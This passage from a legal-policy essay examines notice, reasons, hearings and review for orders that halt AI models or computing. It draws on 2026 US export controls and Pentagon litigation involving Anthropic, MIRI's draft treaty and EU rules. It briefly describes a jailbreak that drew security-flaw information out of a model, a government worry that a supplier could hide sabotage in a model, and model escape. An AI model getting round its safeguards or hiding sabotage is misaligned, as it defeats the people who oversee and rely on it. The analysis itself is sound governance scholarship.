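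Neither measure stopped any computing hardware, and both came from one national government, so they are imperfect guides to an international halt. But they show how much notice, explanation and review an AI developer received when officials were in a hurry.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, a model of the same class, only to organisations it had vetted, because Mythos was very good at finding security flaws in software. Fable had extra safeguards that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model.

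At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that evening. The next day a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

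Masnick and Cushing explain in *Due process stories* that Anthropic could obey the order only by shutting out every customer, because it did not know which ones were foreign. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. An order to stop one training run could similarly stop other work, so a halt body should find out which operations a company can stop separately before it writes the order.

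The wording also covered people who had helped make Fable safer. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had tested the model's safeguards before launch, and its foreign staff would have lost access along with everyone else.

Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had used a series of prompts to get the model to provide information about a handful of security flaws. Officials described the evidence to Anthropic only verbally. The company replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if such a finding justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release a new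 one.

That account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, and the government had a serious argument for acting quickly. If a jailbreak gives attackers the full hacking ability of a powerful model, they can do lasting damage before a hearing ends. Keeping the details secret from the developer is harder to defend, because the developer needs them to repair the safeguard.

Anthropic's statement mentions no hearing or expiry date and gives the legal basis only as "national security authorities". The Commerce Department normally controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including public consultation on rules and the usual route to judicial review. In Vermeule's terms, this is close to a black hole, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The department's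 regulations generally allow an appeal to one of its under secretaries within 45 days, but the restriction stays in force unless that official suspends it.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. By November it was offering a successor, Fable 5.2, to the general public. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

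### Executive discretion and an unpublished framework

Four days before the letter arrived, J. Benton Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that President Trump's new executive order on AI relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The export controls on Fable and Mythos fit his description well. The Commerce Department sent a letter to one company without publishing a draft rule that other developers could comment on.

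The government could have published general criteria beforehand or given written reasons soon afterwards, even if rulemaking takes months, as defenders of discretion can argue.

Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, which he calls a de facto licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

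A developer cannot argue that its model falls outside rules it cannot read. The government could at least say which models need approval, even if it kept its list of dangerous abilities secret. The question about foreign governments matters most for an international halt. If American developers are not allowed to share their models abroad, foreign inspectors could not test the evidence behind a halt order, and other states would have to rely on the US government's account of it.

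### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

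The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next:

- On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
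- On 27 February President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He added, "This decision is final."
- On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on the security risk.
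- On 3 March Hegseth formally made the designation.
- On 4 March Anthropic received a letter that took effect immediately and allowed 30 days for an appeal to the department. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

Anthropic saw Michael's memorandum only after it sued. Rita Lin, the judge in California, inferred that officials had written it to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced. This shows a weakness in requiring a halt body to publish its reasons within three days of acting, because the Pentagon wrote down its reasons in three days and, according to Lin, they were still not the real ones. Heath's forced dissent would help because advisers would have to record their views before the decision.

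Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A 2010 law on military procurement lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems without first hearing from the supplier. But he must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 normally gives the company notice and 30 days to respond before an exclusion. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the secretary may act first, but must then notify the company and consider its response as soon as practicable. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

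| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | The announcements of 27 February and the designation under the 2010 law | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the measures | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
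| Time from lawsuit to final ruling | 171 days | 200 days |

After the first two rulings, Anthropic could work with other federal agencies but not with the Pentagon. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon, MeriTalk reported.

### When American officials may act before a hearing

American courts have long allowed officials to act in an emergency before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the warehouse refused to hand them over without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy bad food at once, because people might eat it before a hearing was held. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would be liable if the food had been sound.

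*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) involved something closer to a compute halt. A federal law required inspectors to stop a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public or the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the law, though it accepted that inspectors would make some mistakes. It noted that the law set fairly specific standards for these orders and provided a quick response. A company could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. An order also expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine.

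In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators suspended a bank president without a hearing after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. A unanimous Supreme Court accepted this because the public had a strong interest in safe banks and the grand jury's charge gave independent support for the suspension. It warned that a long enough delay would violate the Constitution.

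Under these rulings, officials can act before holding a hearing when waiting could cause serious harm, but they need safeguards against acting on a baseless suspicion and must hold a meaningful hearing afterward. The export controls meet the first condition if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared. Amazon's report gave the officials' suspicion some outside support, although nobody as independent as a grand jury had assessed the report. The order is hardest to defend on the requirement for a later hearing. Under the mining law's timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer to a request for relief within a week.

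### The government's security case

The strongest reason for excluding Anthropic was that the military depended on software it did not control. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, the government argued that the company might withdraw its technology at any time because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier can do this to any customer, but soldiers in the middle of an operation may not be able to switch to another product, whereas a bank usually can.

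Officials also cited specific incidents. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to request exceptions to the two bans. An Anthropic executive had later questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The commercial version of Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The government argued that because nobody can fully inspect an AI model, a supplier it did not trust could hide harmful behaviour in the next version. Testing might miss this, and the military might discover it only in combat. On this view, officials should not have to wait for proof of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects that Anthropic wanted to supply a vital system while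 keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

The government said Anthropic could ask the department to reconsider and could sue. Hegseth's defenders could argue that this satisfied *Mallen*, since the country was at war, the public interest was great and the company could seek review afterwards. But the official who assessed the risk was also negotiating with the company, which made the assessment a much weaker safeguard than the grand jury in *Mallen*.

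### Why the California court required a prior hearing

Judge Lin applied the *Mathews* balancing test and accepted that real urgency can excuse the government from holding a hearing first. Her example was a terrorist group that might move its money if warned of a freeze, an argument the European Court of Justice accepted in *Kadi I*. She found no comparable urgency at the Pentagon. Once the Pentagon has installed a copy of Claude, the copy does not change and Anthropic cannot reach it. A sabotaged new version could do no harm until the Pentagon chose to install it, so the Pentagon had time to hear the company first.

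The department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent to wait for a hearing. The government could answer that it needed the time because it already depended on Claude, and that this dependence was the danger.

The ruling also gives unusually clear evidence that a prior hearing can prevent mistakes. Michael's main warning in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company explained in court that it had no technical way to do this, and the government stopped relying on the claim. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have corrected the mistake before the designation if the department had asked. Officials at a body with the power to halt AI computing could easily make similar mistakes about an unfamiliar model, and its developer could correct some of them quickly.

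But a hearing is best at correcting honest mistakes. Lin also found that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. If so, a better explanation of the software might not have changed Hegseth's mind. A prior hearing would still have left a record for a judge to examine, but protection against a retaliatory halt depends mainly on an independent tribunal.

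The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based the minimum procedure it required partly on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. Unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit had applied similar rules to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, the group that also won a hearing in the European courts.

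Lin said the Pentagon could often use the 2010 law without a prior hearing, because many of its targets would be foreign actors with no constitutional right to one. Courts might therefore scrutinize an American order against a foreign AI developer less than they did the orders against Anthropic. The members of a halt treaty could not draw this distinction, because every company would be foreign to most of them.

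Hegseth had also broken the procedural rules of the 2010 law. He stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael provided it instead. If a treaty required a halt body to consider narrower measures, the body could similarly state that none were available without having considered any. A better treaty would require the body to name each alternative it had rejected and explain why.

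### Leaving an unlawful order in force

In *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, so it told the Pentagon to reconsider but left the company on the list. The European Court of Justice similarly kept Kadi's assets frozen for three months. Lin set the designation of Anthropic aside completely because she thought it was also wrong in substance. Her March injunction had already suspended the designation for five months, and the government had not shown that this caused any harm. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

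This suspension gave the court evidence about the danger. A tribunal reviewing a halt could rarely get such evidence, because it would first have to let the suspect model run.

The designation had already led one of Anthropic's partners to switch to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It can resume work with federal agencies after winning in court, but it may not get back customers who have moved to a rival.

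### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the request for a rehearing

In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. As quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its order contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. But the judges also acknowledged that it was difficult to decide what is urgent enough to justify "truncated statutory procedures", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

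In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. They found that Hegseth had acted within that law and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

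The two courts applied different laws, so in principle each designation could have been lawful or unlawful regardless of the other. But the courts considered the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about the Constitution. Katsas and Rao deferred to the government, much as Vermeule would predict, while Lin examined the claim of urgency, as Dyzenhaus wants judges to do.

A body with the power to halt AI computing could use the D.C. Circuit's April reasoning to defend a targeted halt, which would also harm mainly one company. The argument would be less useful for a general halt, which would harm many companies and may be the kind of measure that most needs speed.

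Some critics think the September ruling gives the Pentagon too much power. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

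Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

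Neither the department nor the courts reached a final decision fast enough for a compute halt. On 4 June, three months after the designation, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the department's decision on reconsideration. Lin's emergency ruling came 17 days after the lawsuit, but the final rulings took 171 and 200 days. Under the invented figures used earlier, if correcting a mistake took 200 days, acting without a prior hearing would be justified only if the possible harm exceeded 45 trillion dollars. If a tribunal could correct mistakes within the five days that the mining law allowed for a first answer, the threshold would be about 1.1 trillion dollars.

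## What draft AI agreements and laws say about notice, reasons, hearing and review

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in American courts. If an international body ordered a developer to stop, the developer would depend much more on the treaty that created the body for a way to challenge the order, because national courts would probably treat the body as immune.

No treaty that gives an international body the power to halt AI computing is in force. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals are still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and depend on technology that is not yet good enough to enforce them. But researchers have written one detailed draft treaty and outlined several others. The European Union has a law for restricting AI models, and American companies and legislators have proposed more. These texts set out the rights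 a developer or a government would have, but nobody has used the powers in them to halt AI computing, so it is not known whether officials would respect those rights in a crisis.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more intelligent than people. The draft has 15 articles, with notes explaining the drafting choices. It is meant as an illustration and would leave many details to annexes.

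The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat fewer than developers had used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility open to inspectors. This general ban on the largest runs could last for decades, and the treaty would also provide emergency powers to stop other work.

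Article III gives control to an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree before the Council takes any new step, and either can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the expert agency that would run the treaty from day to day. Other member states have no vote, but the Council may invite those it chooses to join its debates and see sensitive information.

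The veto is a form of review, since it lets someone other than the technical body overturn an order. But only the United States and China have it, so most countries would have too little protection against a mistaken order. If the technical body wrongly paused a French company's training run, France would have to persuade one of those two governments to step in. The United States and China could also easily escape a correct order. If the technical body paused an American company's run because the model was dangerous, the United States could end the pause alone.

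The draft has better procedures for general rules. Under Article XIV, the Council must send proposed amendments to every member state and explain their purpose and expected effects. Any member can recommend an amendment, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and all members can attend a review conference every three years. However, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, and the article provides no comment period. Scher and colleagues want careful revision partly because overzealous officials could "impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little-to-no benefit". Officials could also do this through emergency orders, on which the draft places fewer checks.

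### Orders that expire and orders that do not

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change some of the treaty's limits immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". This power covers the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end it by withholding consent. States abandoned a similar 30-day rule for seabed mining in 1994.

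The Director-General could stop most AI training in the member states for a month by lowering the training limits far enough. Article III does not require the Director-General to warn anyone, give reasons or hear objections. It also does not forbid the Director-General from announcing the same change again on day 31, although either Council member could veto it.

The 30-day limit does not apply to pause orders, which come under Article IV. If monitoring of an approved training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, "until it deems it safe". It does not have to publish its evidence or reconsider the order by a set date. Pausing a whole class could often achieve the same result as changing the limits, and it needs no approval from the Council afterwards. A Director-General who expected the Council to disagree would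 therefore have reason to choose a pause order, though a member could still veto it.

An expiry clause for pause orders could let dangerous training resume just because two governments failed to agree. The technical body could instead have a duty to reconsider the order every 30 days and publish fresh reasons for continuing it. The model would stay off in the meantime, and the developer would learn what it still had to fix.

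Article VII contains the power that most resembles closing a data centre. If the technical body decides that it cannot tell with its methods whether hardware is doing prohibited work, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep checking that it is off. The article also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely.

An owner could lose the use of its computers under this article without having done anything wrong. If researchers discovered a way to disguise training as ordinary use, existing monitors would become unreliable, and every data centre that depended on them might have to close. The draft does not provide for a hearing, although one could get safe computers running again sooner, because the owners might know another way to prove what their chips were doing.

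Article II would make some orders even harder to contest. AI development that breaks the limits without the technical body's authorisation would be presumed to aim at superintelligence. This would apply even to a university that broke the limits by miscounting its calculations, and the treaty has no clause on how the university could prove its mistake. In *Kadi II*, by contrast, the authorities bore the burden of proof.

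### What firms could ask for

Articles V to IX regulate how companies house, make and use chips, and what research they may do. They impose many duties to give notice, nearly all owed to the technical body. Member states must tell it 14 days before anyone moves AI chips and update their list of large clusters every 90 days. The body has no duty to warn a data centre's owner before ordering a shutdown.

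Under Article IV, a company needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it starts a monitored training run. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes without giving reasons or meeting a deadline. A prior hearing would be easy to hold because the training has not begun and waiting creates no danger.

Another version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a partial remedy. Its *Article IV* lets member states appeal to the agency's director or the Executive Council over "excessive delays". Companies cannot appeal, and the agency can still pause training until it considers the training safe.

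Companies and researchers can make direct requests to the technical body only about research. Under Article VIII, one of its divisions must answer questions about which research is restricted, and it can change the categories when a researcher or organisation asks. This would help a laboratory stay within the rules, but it would not help a company whose computers were already off. The division has no deadline for replying.

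Firms would still have some protection under national law, since governments would enforce much of the treaty. Article IX requires penalties for illegal research to be "proportionate to the severity of the violation", and national courts would presumably judge that. Scher and colleagues note that the American government must pay compensation if it takes private property for public use. But a national court could not order the technical body to withdraw its decision. If the court freed a company from the local enforcement measure, as European judges did for Kadi, the company's government could be in breach of the treaty.

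The draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, but does not give an accused company or its government the same access. In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues suggest that the division supervising research could adapt the methods intelligence agencies use to keep secrets. One such method is the "third party rule", which stops an agency from passing on another country's information without permission, possibly even to the officials who oversee the agency. If the technical body relied on American intelligence to stop a project in India, the United States could use this rule to keep the evidence from any tribunal India managed to create. *Kadi II* allowed evidence to be withheld from the person it concerned, but the judges could still see it.

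### Disputes between states and the use of force

Under Article XI, any member state can complain that another has broken the treaty. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to decide. The Council can hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

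Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They chose five days because AI develops quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

The exchange under Article XI is too slow to stop a training run. Sixteen H100 chips would take an estimated 7.3 days to perform 10²² calculations. If larger clusters were equally efficient, 100,000 chips would reach the treaty's upper limit in less than three hours. By the time the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint, they could have performed about 13 times the permitted number of calculations. The draft therefore relies on a separate rule in Article IV, which requires a member state to halt an illegal run as soon as it discovers one. If the host government obeyed that rule, the Article XI exchange would serve as a hearing after the halt.

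Only states can use this procedure. A developer would need its government to take up its case, as people on the United Nations sanctions list did until 2006. Even a willing government might not get a reply, because the deadlines apply to an accused state, not to the technical body. If France raised a concern about how the technical body was applying the treaty, the body would not have to respond within 36 hours.

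The Council is also poorly placed to judge its own members. Its decisions generally require consensus, so either the United States or China could probably block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages states to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, an option that Article XI omits.

Article XII permits what MIRI's *Summary* calls "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations". A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Except in an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

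The attacking state must publish a statement when the attack begins "or as soon as security permits". In it, the state must explain its purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and promise to stop once the conditions it names are met. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

A government that bombed a data centre would therefore have to explain itself publicly, while the technical body could pause a training run without giving any explanation. The same four-part statement would work well for a pause order, especially the conditions for stopping, from which the developer would learn how to get its computers back. The statement would also need to include evidence, which Article XII does not require from the attacking state. Review is much less useful after an airstrike than after a pause, because the Council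 cannot undo destruction or deaths.

### Outlines of other international bodies

Other proposals contain less legal detail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would oversee audits of AI models and of companies' information security and governance. If the institutes shared these audits with the developer, the developer would have written reasons for a pause and could correct factual errors. But a network could make review harder, because a developer that wanted to appeal would first need to know which institute had made the decision and which court, if any, could hear the appeal.

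In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues design a "Compute Pause Button". An expert panel would regularly revise the limits on computing, and regulators could change them quickly. The tools include hardware that can shut down a large cluster remotely or automatically when it exceeds a limit.

They compare their system to taxation. Governments write the tax code, make employers withhold tax from wages, and audit returns later. An automatic shutdown resembles withholding because it takes effect before any official has looked at the individual case. Withholding is tolerable because people can reclaim money and appeal against the tax office. The owner of a cluster would likewise need a fast way to report a faulty meter, with someone on duty who could switch the cluster back on.

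Martin and Kelly argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026) that the development and deployment of advanced AI can be constrained in ways open to verification, reporting and independent audit. Independent audits would give a halt order a much firmer basis than a company's own reports. The order would still need review, because the auditor checks the developer and not the body that issues the order.

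Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, conclude that technology leaders' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. When states act urgently, they can easily postpone procedural protections, as they did during the ten years before the United Nations sanctions had an Ombudsperson. If states negotiate an AI treaty in a hurry, the first version should already include the right to reasons and a later hearing.

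### The European Union's rules for restricting a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers most of the four requirements, though it controls the supply of AI models rather than computing. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

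The Commission may, but does not have to, begin with a "structured dialogue", in which a provider whose model poses a systemic risk can offer to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the case, which lets both sides avoid a withdrawal.

Other rights are compulsory. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, which covers the safety of ordinary products such as toys and electrical goods. Adapted to AI models, it works as follows:

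1. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision.
2. It must inform the provider without delay and explain how, and by when, the provider can challenge the decision.
3. Before deciding, it must give the provider at least 10 working days to put its case.
4. If urgency makes that impossible, it can act first. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

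The exception for urgency applies only to the prior hearing. Even in an emergency, the Commission has to give its reasons and tell the provider how to challenge them. This closely resembles what the European Court of Justice required in *Kadi I*. It also limits the damage if Vermeule is right that officials will claim urgency whenever they can, since an exaggerated claim only delays the hearing.

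Article 18 has weaknesses that a body with the power to halt AI computing should not copy. It uses "as soon as possible" and "promptly" instead of fixed deadlines. The Pentagon had a similarly loose duty to consider Anthropic's response, and it took about three months to decide. Under Article 18, the authority that made the decision also conducts the prompt review, so the review is not independent.

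A provider can ask the EU courts for independent review. But the measure stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, and a final judgment often takes more than a year. The rights also belong only to the provider, so a hospital that relied on the model would have no right to a hearing under Article 18, even if the withdrawal harmed it most.

### American bills and plans

Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act. In August 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and hoped to add rules on containing AI models. His proposal followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. Containment rules will raise the same procedural questions as a halt, because a developer and a regulator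 may disagree about whether a model has escaped, and someone will have to decide quickly.

Politico published Anthropic's own proposal in October without the company's permission. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Developers would get independent review before a measure took effect, which is more than MIRI's draft or the EU's rules offer. The proposal would also have protected Anthropic from the June export controls, which followed what War on the Rocks describes as a 24-hour scramble.

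Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. The word "imminent" is a strong argument for their view, because the best time to stop a dangerous training run is early, when the risk may be serious but is not yet imminent. A company that builds such models also has an interest in making them hard to block. But requiring a judge's approval would make it much harder for officials to punish a company for its opinions, which Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done.

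Having to go to court need not cause a long delay. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The applicant must present specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also describe any attempt to notify the other side and explain why the judge should not require notice.

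The judge must record the hour of issue in the order, describe the harm and explain why the judge did not hear the other side. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a similar period for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. The other side can ask the judge to end the order by giving two days' notice, or less if the judge allows.

Rule 65 therefore lets a court act within hours but still requires reasons, a later hearing and an expiry date. A treaty could give the same job to a judge who is always on call. The judge would need secure access to technical evidence and an engineer to help interpret it. The judge might also approve every request, having heard only from the halt body. Recording each request and refusal would at least let outsiders see how often the judge refused.

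Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests another way to make time for a hearing. He wants the government to have the power to block risky training, and he proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. During that wait, officials could disclose their concerns, test the model and hear from the company without adding any delay. The wait would not help if a model became dangerous during training, but officials would have to make fewer emergency decisions.

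*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research and how well people were supervising it. Developers would also have to report any important change within four business days, which would help officials notice problems sooner. If officials later based an order on these reports, they could discuss the evidence openly with the developer, because the developer had written it. Competitors and the public would see only a summary.

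### Comparing the texts

The table compares the powers in MIRI's draft with the EU's power to restrict a model. "None" means the text does not provide that protection, though an annex or national law might add it.

| Measure | Notice | Reasons | Hearing | Review | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Article III: urgent change to limits | None | None | None | Veto by the United States or China | 30 days unless the Council approves |
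| MIRI, Article IV: refusal of a training run | None | None | None | None | None |
| MIRI, Article IV: pause order | None | None | None | Veto by the United States or China | None |
| MIRI, Article VII: order to switch off hardware | None | None | None | Veto by the United States or China | None |
| MIRI, Article XI: complaint against a state | Complaint sent to the accused state | Content of the complaint; none for the Council's decision | Accused state has five days to explain | None of the Council's decision | None |
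| MIRI, Article XII: sabotage or military action | Public statement, possibly late | Yes, but without evidence | None | Executive Council, afterwards | When the stated conditions are met |
| EU: restriction on a model | Without delay | Exact grounds | At least 10 working days before, or as soon as possible afterwards | The Commission itself if it acted first; EU courts | None fixed |

### Whether speed and great-power consent excuse the gaps

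Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for their design: the technical body has to be able to act quickly, and the treaty is worthless unless the United States and China join. They expect both countries to insist on a large say, and they think the treaty will be more flexible if fewer governments have to approve changes. They could also argue that a company might use appeals to stall while its model kept training, and that negotiators can put hearings in an annex, just as each country settled the details of nuclear inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

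Urgency can justify issuing an order before a hearing, but not withholding reasons or refusing a hearing afterwards. A company could not use an appeal to delay compliance if the order stayed in force until the tribunal ruled. Annexes could add the missing rights, but these would be safer in the main text, because the technical body could propose changes to an annex whenever it found the rights inconvenient.

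The need for American and Chinese consent is harder to answer. Neither country is likely to let foreign judges decide whether its most important AI projects can continue. The two countries might accept a tribunal that checked only the procedure, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber did in NORI's case. If they refused even such limited review for their own companies, they could still allow it for companies from other countries. This would be unequal, but better for the other members than the present draft.

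The strongest objection to leaving out reasons and appeals is that governments may refuse to obey. The United States and China are in charge of the technical body and are also home to the leading AI companies. If the body told India to switch off a data centre without explanation, Indian officials could reasonably suspect that an American or Chinese company wanted to remove a competitor. Leaving the treaty would be slow and expensive, since a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A government might prefer to disobey quietly, which could lead to an airstrike under Article XII.

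Defenders of the draft can point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted since 1970 and has 191 parties even though it lets only five of them have nuclear weapons. States evidently can accept unequal rules when they think the danger is serious enough. But they knew those rules before they signed. A government that receives an unexplained order has to trust the people who sent it, and often has to comply within hours and at great expense.

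Scher and colleagues partly accept this point. They worry that using different inspection methods for different data centres "might hurt the viability of the agreement if it is viewed as unfair". They also chose short deadlines for disputes, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. Both arguments apply equally to an order that pauses a training run. Writing a page of reasons would take the technical body very little effort, and it could give a suspicious government grounds to comply while it prepared its appeal.

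## Survey experiments on whether fair procedure makes global decisions acceptable

Much of the advice on procedure relies on the claim that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if officials made it openly and fairly. For example, a government that distrusts the United States and China might still obey an order from MIRI's proposed technical body if the body gave reasons. Political scientists have tested the general claim with survey experiments, mostly on ordinary citizens and on decisions far less drastic than a halt to AI computing.

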